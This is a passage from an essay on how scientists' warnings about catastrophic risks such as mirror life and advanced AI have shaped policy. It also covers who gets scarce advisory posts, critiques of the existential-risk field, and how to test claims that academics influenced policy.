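In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and their response became a famous precedent for collective warnings by scientists. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how they wrote to the American scientific academies, called in 1974 for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and agreed guidelines the following year at Asilomar in California. As far as anyone can tell, scientists observed the halt, and the guidelines became the basis for much of the regulation of this research in the United States and elsewhere. But the meeting included about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist, and its agenda left out biological warfare. Critics have suspected that the scientists were trying to avoid stricter rules from outside.

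The mirror-life authors also went to Asilomar, in February 2025. Two of them report in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in signing a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. In June the group continued the discussion at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, this time with lawyers, ethicists and social scientists. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that hundreds of people at the two meetings supported the need for safeguards. This count is not independent, because Relman is also one of the 38 mirror-life authors.

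Scientists found it harder to agree on how early to stop research towards a mirror cell. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) describes a September 2025 meeting in Manchester on the risks and benefits. Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some scientists want to make one because it would produce useful mirror molecules cheaply. Others think it is too large a step towards a mirror cell. Slides in the files of the US National Academies recommend against funding any "key enabling technologies", which is considerably broader than the proposal in *Science*.

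### What funders and governments did

Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, responded first, holding a roundtable on 22 January 2025, within six weeks of the paper's publication. Two of its authors, Greg Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, were among the twelve people present, but the group's conclusions were more cautious than the paper's. The published notes, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), record some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away. The participants thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, though nobody could give antibiotics to a whole ecosystem. They warned that stopping all research on mirror life would leave Britain less able to manage the risks.

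UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, did no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. Several American funders said they would not support work aimed at creating mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, which it has no power to impose. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium themselves.

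In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, World Health Organization staff quoted the paper's main recommendation and accepted that catastrophic harm is plausible. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board followed on 9 March with a brief, *Mirror Life*. It described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines, but neither the brief nor the WHO document binds governments.

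The United States adopted the most important rule so far on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote specifies that the first kind "includes creation of mirror organisms." Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for such limits, noted that officials published the policy "without fanfare" (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

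Academics very probably deserve credit for the footnote. The President had ordered the wider policy in May 2025, mainly because of fears about laboratory accidents, and officials would have written it without the paper. But if scientists had not spent eighteen months warning about the organism, officials would have had little reason to name it, since nobody had made it or was trying to.

The practical effect is smaller, because the policy only withholds government funding and the authors knew of nobody still pursuing mirror bacteria by 2025. Privately funded research remains legal, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, according to another footnote. The policy also doesn't mention complete sets of mirror genes or proteins, the stage at which Adamala and colleagues wanted governments to intervene. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according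 to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

The campaign against creating mirror life continues. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, academics who helped host a meeting in Singapore at the end of September propose increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a living mirror cell. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* suggests working through funders, publishers, and suppliers of chemicals and software, who could refuse to help such a project. This is probably more realistic than waiting for a treaty, since a laboratory would need many unusual materials that only a few suppliers sell.

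### The scientists who disagree

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and he thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less dangerous than existing drug-resistant germs. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said that mirror bacteria would compete badly with normal ones, and he was unconvinced that it made sense to raise an alarm so early. Bellard (2025) quotes the bioengineer David Van Valen, who found it a little surprising that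 mirror life got so much attention when other technologies were already disrupting society.

Some evidence supports the original authors. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined their analysis and supported its main findings. Fady and a colleague ran computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. But Fady accepts that nobody has properly tested the claim about immunity, and his think tank offers grants for experiments on it, which laboratories could do using only mirror molecules.

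Perrin's objections matter less for the recommendation not to create mirror bacteria than for the proposed limits on the mirror ribosome. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so the world gives up very little by not creating the bacteria, and even someone who thought a catastrophe quite unlikely could reasonably agree to that. Banning the ribosome would mean giving up something valuable, so a government would need to know how large the danger is.

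### The AI letters

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has also funded the Cambridge centre, published an open letter on AI in March 2023. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company that spring. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

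Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no particular action, which is presumably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Within about a week, Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September.

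The statement may have had less influence than the timing suggests, because Sunak had met the heads of the same companies six days before it appeared and officials were already working on AI. It probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

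Academics have also warned about AI in a joint paper, as others did about mirror life. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It also asked governments to be ready to license the most powerful systems and restrict their use. At a summit in Seoul that week, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, but no government adopted the one-third target. The proposals were about as specific as those for mirror life, so vagueness alone can't explain why AI researchers have achieved less.

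In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Steve Bannon, who had advised Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. No government adopted the ban. In December Trump signed an order intended to discourage American states from regulating AI. Senator Sanders proposed a ban in September 2026, around the time Hinton briefed senators, but Congress has not passed it.

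On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on the automation of AI research. They warned that the pace of progress could become uncontrollable within a few years. In some of their tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A forecast with a date is easier to check than a general warning about extinction, but governments have had too little time to respond to this one.

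### Was mirror life just cheap to give up?

An obvious explanation for the contrast is that almost nobody lost anything when governments discouraged mirror life. The known American grant was worth $3 million or $4 million. Cuéllar and colleagues describe mirror biology as a tiny part of synthetic biology and cite an estimate that a determined effort to create mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. AI companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. Governments also expect AI to bring economic growth and military advantage.

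If scientists agree on mirror life because they have little to lose, they should agree less where they have more at stake. The dispute over the mirror ribosome fits this well, since nearly everyone opposes creating mirror organisms but opinion is divided on the ribosome, which could help to make drugs. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception, because many biologists paused experiments they wanted to do, though the guidelines later allowed most of the work to continue.

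The American policy itself is harder to explain this way. In the same document, officials also prohibited research that many scientists wanted to do, such as making viruses more transmissible or recreating extinct ones like the 1918 influenza virus. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins argued that the policy would discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford, who has long favoured stricter rules, feared it could prove too loose or too strict. The administration went ahead anyway, so a government can override researchers and existing funding.

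Low stakes therefore explain the scientists' agreement better than the government's action. The American government acted because it already had a policy to write, and adding mirror organisms took six words and offended hardly anyone. AI researchers have had no comparable opportunity. The people building the most advanced systems have signed warnings but kept building, partly because each expects a rival to continue. Mirror organisms are also fairly easy to define, while a law against superintelligence would have to identify a forbidden system before anyone had built it.

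### Overstatement and partisanship

Public warnings that turn out to be exaggerated damage later ones. In January 1991, Sagan predicted that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming across South Asia. The wells burned for months, but the smoke did not rise high enough to have more than regional effects. Critics used the mistake against his work on nuclear war, although smoke from burning cities might well behave differently. The National Academy of Sciences rejected him for membership the next year. Many colleagues had long disliked his popular work, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings hurt him, but a younger scientist without his fame would have had more to lose.

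Warnings also become more extreme as other people repeat them. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out mirror microbes causing lethal infections in many species, but *The Scientist* ran a headline saying the microbes could end all life on Earth. Academics cannot prevent every such headline, but they can give journalists a short sentence that includes the uncertainty, because journalists will otherwise write their own. The letter of March 2023 had a more basic problem, because its organisers did not check names properly at first and had to remove people who had never signed.

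Putting a date in a warning is particularly risky. If a scientist warns that people have a year to act and nothing obvious has happened when the year ends, politicians may conclude that the danger was imaginary, even if the warning was only that it would become harder to prevent. Fortunately, the deadline in "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" was at least ten years away, and the paper gave a wide range.

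An experiment with about 4,000 Americans, published in 2023, suggests that academics who take a side in party politics can lose many readers and gain almost none. The economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed some of the participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and were over a third less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. However, *Nature* is not an individual academic, and an endorsement is more partisan than a warning about a virus.

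Having Bannon and Rice sign the superintelligence statement was a sensible precaution against this, though celebrities also signed, and some of the coverage was about them instead of the proposal. The mirror-life authors could not choose their political allies in the same way, because their footnote is part of a policy that grew out of the angry American argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. According to the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, that policy replaced a 2024 policy from the Biden administration, and the next president could replace it just as quickly. An official who wanted to restore funding for virology might delete the mirror-life footnote without objecting to it. The mirror-life authors would do well to ask both parties for a short, separate law while hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it.

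## How few posts there are and who fills them

Academics can write an open letter on their own initiative, but they must be chosen to become a chief scientific adviser, join a UN panel or advise the President, and there are few places.

| Post | Places | Who holds them | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific advisers, Britain (May 2026) | 24, two with interim holders | 20 professors; 11 women | Often advertised; applicant numbers rarely public |
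| President's science council, United States (March 2026) | 13 filled, up to 24 possible | 1 university scientist; 2 women | The President chooses |
| UN panel on AI (February 2026) | 40 | About equal numbers of men and women | More than 2,600 candidates |
| Authors of the climate panel's latest full assessment (2018 selection) | 721 | One third women | Nearly 2,900 nominees |
| Permanent academic jobs in existential risk | Perhaps a few dozen worldwide | No reliable count | Few vacancies |

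The British figures come from the government's list, *Chief Scientific Advisers*. Some of the 20 professors work full-time for public bodies such as the Met Office, so fewer than 20 are working academics. The total may also have fallen since May. *Chris McDonald MP* (2025), a minister's official biography that the government updated in 2026, mentions a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the two departments it seems to have replaced each had an adviser.

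These advisers cover subjects from farming to crime. If each of the 24 stays about four years, six posts fall vacant in a typical year. Perhaps five of the 24 posts, including those at the health department and the Foreign Office, would suit the epidemiologist who wants a mask stockpile. She can expect little more than one suitable vacancy a year, and other senior disease specialists can apply too.

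Committees offer more places. The Institute for Government counts over 70 scientific advisory committees and councils across the British government. If they average a dozen members, they have more than 800 seats, though most of those seats probably have little to do with catastrophes.

The last row of the table is a guess, because nobody seems to have counted the permanent academic jobs in existential risk. The number must be small, since Oxford's institute has closed and the Cambridge centre has recently advertised even its directorship and an assistant professorship as fixed-term. The shortage of permanent jobs affects the other rows too, because a government that wants an academic on secondment needs her university to keep her job open, and a researcher whose contract ends in ten months has no job to go back to.

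The UN chose 40 people for its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, or about 1.5 per cent. The IPCC, the climate panel, took about a quarter of its nominees for its latest full assessment. A climate scientist nominated by her government therefore has a much better chance of advising the world's governments than an AI researcher does, although IPCC work is unpaid and takes years.

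Candidates' chances also differed widely from the average. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the AI panel to share a nationality or an employer. If 400 of the candidates were American, to use an invented figure, at most two of them, or 0.5 per cent, could succeed, while someone from a small country with only three candidates might have had a very good chance.

### How appointers choose

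Governments and international bodies fill these places in four main ways, and often combine them. The most accessible is an open call. In August 2025 the British government advertised several senior scientific posts, including chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport, in *We're hiring looking for scientific experts for high profile roles* (2025). Patricia Thornley held the transport post by May 2026. The UN also used an open call for its AI panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

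Other bodies choose members by nomination. Smith reports that the secretary of the Air Force nominated this year's 14 new members of the US Air Force's science board and that the secretary of war approved them. An academic who wants such a seat has to be known to somebody in the department, even if she is the best person in her field.

Personal recommendation matters most in an emergency. Chief scientific advisers who need a modeller within days cannot run a competition, so they phone people they know or ask them for names. This is sensible at first but harder to defend six months later, which is one reason the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the government's emergency committee to recruit openly.

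Reappointing a past member is the easiest way to fill a post for everyone involved, because she knows the work and officials know she is responsive. Taylor notes that two of the 13 people on the President's science council had served before, Lisa Su under Joe Biden and Michael Dell under George W. Bush. Of the IPCC's 721 authors, 53 per cent were new, so nearly half had already worked on one of its reports.

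### Why one post leads to another

Sociologists call this cumulative advantage: having held one post or honour makes the next easier to obtain. Robert Merton described the process in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have much receive more. Merton argued that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do similar work, readers give the famous one most of the credit. He drew heavily on interviews with Nobel laureates by Harriet Zuckerman, a younger sociologist, and later admitted that she should have been his co-author. (It would be hard to find a better example of the effect.)

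Merton also wrote about the "41st chair". The French Academy has only 40 seats, so it has always excluded people as good as its members, including Descartes, Molière and Proust. The UN's AI panel has 40 seats too. Its weakest member and the best rejected candidate were probably almost equally good, but only the member can now list the panel on her CV.

As a hypothetical example of how strong the effect could be, suppose that 5 per cent of 2,600 applicants have served on a similar body before, and that each is ten times as likely to succeed as a newcomer.

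- There are 130 experienced applicants and 2,470 newcomers.
- Counting each experienced applicant as ten newcomers gives 1,300 + 2,470 = 3,770.
- The experienced applicants can expect 1,300 ÷ 3,770 of the places, or about 34 per cent. That is about 14 seats out of 40.
- An experienced applicant has a chance of about 10.6 per cent, and a newcomer about 1.1 per cent.

If both apply to five such bodies and their chances don't change, the experienced applicant has about a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one seat, and the newcomer about 5 per cent. A single piece of luck could therefore give two epidemiologists who were equally good at 35 very different careers by 55.

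Some of the advantage is deserved. People who have served on a panel have learned how to draft for ministers, and those who were bad at it may not be asked again. The best evidence separating luck from merit comes from research grants. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers whose applications had scored just above and just below the line for a grant. The two groups were almost equally good, but the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years, partly because the losers applied less often. Nobody seems to have run the same test on advisory posts. If the result carries over, an academic narrowly rejected by one panel should apply to the next.

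Many careers in British science advice fit the pattern. Chris Whitty was a departmental chief scientific adviser, then the government's interim adviser, and then chief medical officer. McLean advised the Ministry of Defence before she advised the Prime Minister. Patrick Vallance, her predecessor, became science minister in 2024, and in July 2026 the government made him chair of its AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026). At least four of the 24 advisers on the May list took part in SAGE during the pandemic.

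Yoshua Bengio is the clearest international example. He shared the Turing Award for 2018, joined the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board in 2023, took charge of the International AI Safety Report the same year, and became co-chair of the UN's AI panel in 2026. Each appointment was easy to justify because he is one of the most cited scientists alive, but together they leave several advisory bodies dependent on one person's judgment.

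Honours, like posts, help people get further posts. Of the roughly 30 people Biden named to the President's science council, 20 already belonged to at least one of the country's three national academies, the National Academies (2021) announced. Existing members elect new ones to these academies, so scientists had in effect done much of Biden's selection for him. Wealth can help at least as much as academic honours. Only four of Trump's first 13 members have doctorates, according to FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), an article by a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, but most have run a large technology company.

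### Who testifies and who advises

Most studies of witnesses and advisers predate the current interest in AI, and none of those below covers only catastrophic risk. But they all show that governments hear from some kinds of academics far more than from others.

Thomas Maher, Charles Seguin and colleagues (2020), in *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, found 15,506 appearances by social scientists at 10,347 hearings. Economists testified far more often than political scientists, psychologists, sociologists or anthropologists, with anthropologists last. Testimony on behalf of think tanks also grew, especially among political scientists. A committee is therefore more likely to invite an economist who can present a mask stockpile as a good investment than a sociologist who has studied why people refuse to wear masks, though the sociologist would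 be at least as useful.

Most witnesses at British parliamentary hearings used to be men. Richard Berry and Sean Kippin of the research group Democratic Audit counted witnesses at House of Commons committees over about a month in autumn 2013 and found that roughly three in four were men. Committees have little control over part of this imbalance, because a minister or chief executive has to attend whatever their sex. In 2018 the committee chairs therefore set a target that women should make up at least 40 per cent of the witnesses whom committees can choose freely.

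Kim Robin van Daalen and colleagues (2020), in *Symptoms of a broken system*, looked at 115 COVID-19 expert and decision-making groups from 87 countries and found that men were the majority in 85 per cent of them. Some of these groups included ministers as well as scientists, so the figure measures who sat on them more than whom scientists recommended.

Two of the 13 members of the President's council are women, compared with 11 of the 24 British advisers. The UN describes its AI panel as gender-balanced. The shortage of women in these posts is therefore not inevitable, and probably depends a good deal on whether the person making the appointments cares about it.

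The regional imbalance among authors is harder to correct than the imbalance between men and women. People from developing countries and former communist economies made up 44 per cent of the IPCC's 721 authors, up from 37 per cent for the previous assessment, though these countries have most of the world's population. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Esteve Corbera, Laura Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced where contributors to the previous report on cutting emissions had trained and with whom they had published. Universities in the United States and Britain dominated the training. A small number of contributors wrote together regularly. Most contributors came from economics, engineering or the natural sciences, and hardly any came from the humanities. A panel with members from 40 countries may therefore contain many people who learned the same methods at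 the same few universities.

### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre argue that this narrowness is dangerous when the subject is human extinction. They claim that a small group with shared values and funders has defined the problem for everyone else and may recommend responses that make catastrophe more likely.

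Cremer and Kemp call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs in it. The first, transhumanism, is that enhanced or posthuman forms of life are worth exploring. The second, total utilitarianism, is that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, which makes creating more happy people good in itself. The third, strong longtermism, is that the effects on the far future matter most, at least in some decisions. Cremer and Kemp accept that few researchers fully hold all three, but they find large parts of them in the field's best-known books.

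These beliefs matter to policy because the definition of existential risk depends on them. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war next week, and also if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would probably find this strange. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men. They admit that nobody knows how much of the wider population would agree with these views, and that an unusual view may be correct.

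Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars of existential risk seek influence and are getting it, in response to the possible objection that these scholars only explore ideas and leave decisions to others. They point out that Boris Johnson referred to Toby Ord's work while Prime Minister, that a vision-setting report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was bringing the scholars' advice to the British government.

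If new technology causes most of the danger, the obvious remedy is to stop developing the dangerous parts. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field usually treats this as impossible or undesirable and instead proposes developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones. Ord's book *The Precipice* rates AI as the largest risk but recommends research on safe AI rather than a halt. *Future Proof*, the think tank's 2021 report, made the same recommendation. The field is often much more willing to restrict dangerous biology. Cremer and Kemp suspect this is because the future these researchers want includes advanced AI but not making viruses more infectious.

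Cremer and Kemp worry even more about what governments might do in the name of survival. In a 2019 article, Bostrom considered a world in which anybody could easily make a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested that such a world might need everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones monitored by officials. Cremer and Kemp expect a would-be dictator to find such ideas useful. They call governments' habit of meeting a threat with emergency powers the "stomp reflex", and cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disasters. The nuclear threat has already led the United States to give its President sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

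Cremer and Kemp first propose separating the scientific questions from the moral ones, which the field has mixed together. Specialists in volcanoes can study whether an eruption could cause famine, but they have no special authority on whether a future without new technology would be a tragedy. Cremer and Kemp also want a wider range of researchers in the field, and want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider its policy recommendations before governments act on them.

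### How well the argument holds up

The complaint that the field won't ask anyone to stop building AI was more justified in 2021 than it is now. Many of the field's best-known members have since signed letters calling for a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. The biologists who warned about mirror life also asked everyone to give up a technology before it existed. These appeals are inconsistent with a belief that technological progress must continue.

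The evidence for harmful responses is also thin. No government has made anyone wear a freedom tag, and Bostrom was describing what an extremely dangerous world might need. But he published the article in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications, so it is fair to hold him responsible for how an official might read it. The worry about emergency powers rests on older cases in which researchers on existential risk played little part. Those cases give the researchers reason to be careful about what they propose, but are weak evidence that they have done any damage so far.

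A common reply to Cremer and Kemp is that the field is more varied than they suggest. Shahar Avin and others at Cambridge classify catastrophes by which systems fail, without mentioning posthumans, and Shulman and Thornley base their case on the lives of present-day taxpayers. Cremer and Kemp answer that such alternatives have had little influence. They found 24 citations of one alternative framework, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers. They call the comparison imperfect, since Bostrom's papers, published in 2002 and 2013, had more time to collect citations than the framework, published in 2018.

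The paper's history supports both sides. When it came out, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending donors. But almost two dozen people reviewed the draft, and researchers at the Cambridge centre included a version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) as the second chapter of an anthology they edited. The field is therefore not closed to its sharpest critics, though reprinting their work is a smaller commitment than giving them posts or money.

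A second reply is that some questions need specialists, and perhaps only 50 people in the world understand the problem. No assembly of citizens can work out whether a mirror bacterium would escape the immune system. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued mathematically that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial and cannot support such broad conclusions. Even on a generous reading, the theorem assumes that everyone in the group has some ability to solve the problem, which is doubtful for a technical risk.

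Consulting the public on such risks is difficult but has been done for climate change. In 2020 the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK, chosen to resemble the population, spent six weekends hearing evidence and voting on how Britain should reach net zero emissions. An assembly on pandemics could sensibly decide how much to pay for protection against a rare disaster, or whether power station workers should get respirators before office staff. It couldn't judge how well the filters work, and it could hardly discuss in public how someone might make a worse virus. Somebody would also have to choose the experts who briefed the assembly, and would be tempted to pick the same few people.

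Cremer and Kemp's case is strongest where specialists make moral choices without noticing. Their proposal that the public check technical advice is the weakest part. An epidemiologist already answers much of their criticism if she tells the minister when she stops laying out options and starts arguing for one.

### Advice from the people who succeeded

Cumulative advantage also distorts the advice academics receive about influencing policy, since successful people write most of it. *Beware the well-intentioned advice of unusually successful academics* (Oliver and Cairney, 2019) warns that tips based on success stories often reflect unequal access to policymakers and are likely to help mainly people who are already comfortable among them. In a later piece for UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers, Oliver and Cairney describe the typical adviser as a high-status white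 man from a rich country.

Suppose 100 academics follow the advice to be bold and cold-call an official. Five get a meeting, and one of those five later writes an article recommending boldness. The other 95 have no story an editor would want, so readers never learn that the method failed 95 per cent of the time. Oliver and Cairney remark that most entrepreneurs fail, and that success depends more on the setting than on individual skill.

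Engagement is also harder for some academics than for others. Junior researchers without permanent jobs may not be able to spare the time, and women and people of colour may receive more personal abuse when they speak in public. Being "accessible" is easier for a professor with an assistant than for a lecturer with 200 essays to mark. Oliver and Cairney add that most of the attention to their review has gone to its list of top tips, so they have "become part of the problem".

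### Would fairer selection help?

Open calls are useful because they reach people the appointing officials don't know, but they do much less for any single applicant. In the invented example above, if the panel reserved 30 of its 40 seats for newcomers, a newcomer's chance of getting one would rise from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. If the panel refused everybody who had served before, it would rise only to 1.6 per cent. The main argument for bringing in newcomers is therefore that they could improve the panel's advice, since four more newcomers with different training could notice something the other members had missed.

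Fixed terms free up seats at predictable times, but they don't protect members from being dismissed early. The US energy secretary's new advisers have two-year terms, Rigzone reports, so a later secretary could soon choose new ones. A health secretary with enough legal authority doesn't have to wait for terms to end. The Supreme Court confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s authority over the task force on preventive care in June 2025, and he removed its chair and vice-chair the following May, according to Reuters. Fixed terms work best with a law that lets ministers dismiss members only for misconduct.

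Critics of the UN's AI panel want its members' interests published. This would let readers discount a recommendation, but it won't change who gets the seats or the range of recommendations made.

Structured expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' judgments, could make better use of experts who don't hold advisory posts. The organisers ask a large group privately for a best estimate and a range, show everyone the anonymous answers with the reasons, and let them revise. Some methods also test each person on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, so an unknown lecturer can count for more than a famous professor who scores worse.

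The largest attempt to forecast threats to humanity took place in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, questioned 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could win prizes for persuasive ones. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups' estimates barely converged, and the exercise could not settle the number because nobody can tell yet which group was right. But a minister advised only by the experts would not have learned that other careful people thought the danger was a sixth as large, which is useful to know before spending money on it.

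### New posts for extreme risks

Governments could also create more posts. A national chief risk officer, like the one the Lords committee wanted in Britain, could object to a decision before ministers took it, but a prime minister who disliked the objections could replace the officer or stop listening.

In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) compare eight possible arrangements for New Zealand, from a team in the Prime Minister's department to a Ministry for the Future. They recommend a post outside the government, a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks who would work with a select committee. The commissioner would look for risks, rank them by expected harm and publish the results. They model the post on New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment, who serves a five-year term and answers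 to Parliament rather than to ministers.

New Zealand's experience gives good reason to want the commissioner to be independent. The country's first chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, began a series of reports called *Understanding Risk*, but it stopped after his term ended and the government changed. The proposal also states its own main drawback, which is that ministers can ignore a commissioner and sometimes ignore the one for the environment. New Zealand does not seem to have created the post.

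A commissioner would probably do more than a chief risk officer to keep a neglected risk in public view, but less to change a decision that ministers are about to take. A country that can afford only one should perhaps start with the commissioner, because a prime minister would find it harder to abolish an officer of Parliament quietly. Creating a commissioner would do little about the shortage of posts, since it adds only one senior job and a small staff. Boyd and Wilson also want someone chosen specifically for an understanding of extreme risks. In 2021 many of the people with that understanding worked at the institutes Cremer and Kemp were criticising, so Parliament should advertise the job and let the select committee question candidates in public about what they would count as a catastrophe.

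## Testing whether academics changed a policy

Posts and publications are poor evidence that an academic influenced policy. An academic can serve as a commissioner for five years and publish excellent reports without ever changing a decision, and another can change one with a single phone call. Anyone checking a claim of influence should start from the decision and trace back to what led to it.

Suppose a university says that the epidemiologist persuaded the health department to stockpile respirators. An evaluator could test this in six steps:

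1. Name the decision. "She raised awareness of pandemics" is too vague to test. "In June the department changed its specification from surgical masks to respirators" is precise enough.
2. Date the advice. She must have given it before officials made up their minds, which may be months before the minister's announcement.
3. Look for its wording in the official text, and compare that text with the last draft before she wrote. The word "respirator" proves little. If both documents say to replace the straps every 40 months, she probably supplied the number.
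4. Ask what else pushed the same way, such as an outbreak abroad, a manufacturer's lobbying or three other epidemiologists with the same advice.
5. Ask officials as well as advocates, including someone who opposed the purchase. It is best to ask what changed the department's mind before mentioning her name.
6. Estimate what would have happened anyway, for instance from the department's earlier plans or from what similar countries bought.

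The last step is to estimate her counterfactual influence. This estimate is always partly a guess, and the other steps mostly help to improve it. The dates are the easiest thing to check, and sometimes they are enough to answer the question.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the stockpile had a 60 per cent chance of approval without the academics who argued for it and a 70 per cent chance with them. If the respirators would save 1,000 lives, that 10-percentage-point increase saved 100 lives on average.

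Of 100 hypothetical departments in the same position, 70 approve the stockpile with the academics' help, and 60 of those would have approved it anyway. The academics therefore made the difference in 10 departments, or one approval in seven. But in all 70, an official can remember a helpful professor and honestly write that her advice was essential. Nobody will write a letter about the 30 refusals, and a university that treats every letter it receives as proof will claim 70 stockpiles instead of 10.

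Officials who write these letters can overstate a professor's influence without lying. They remember seeing the paper, but they never saw how the meeting would have gone without it. The university has usually asked them for the letter, and they lose nothing by being generous.

The figure of one in seven rests on the assumption that the academics never harmed their own cause. They might instead have won over 15 departments and annoyed 5 that would otherwise have approved, which also leaves 70 approvals. The result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of approval without the academics. Their influence was half as large if that chance was 65 per cent, and twice as large if it was 50 per cent.

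### The REF impact case study

British universities have a financial reason to collect such letters. Public funding bodies divide about £2 billion a year partly on the results of a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In 2021, effects outside academia counted for 25 per cent of each department's result. A department of 19 academics had to submit two impact case studies, so each case study counted for an eighth of the department's result, about ten times as much as a single paper.

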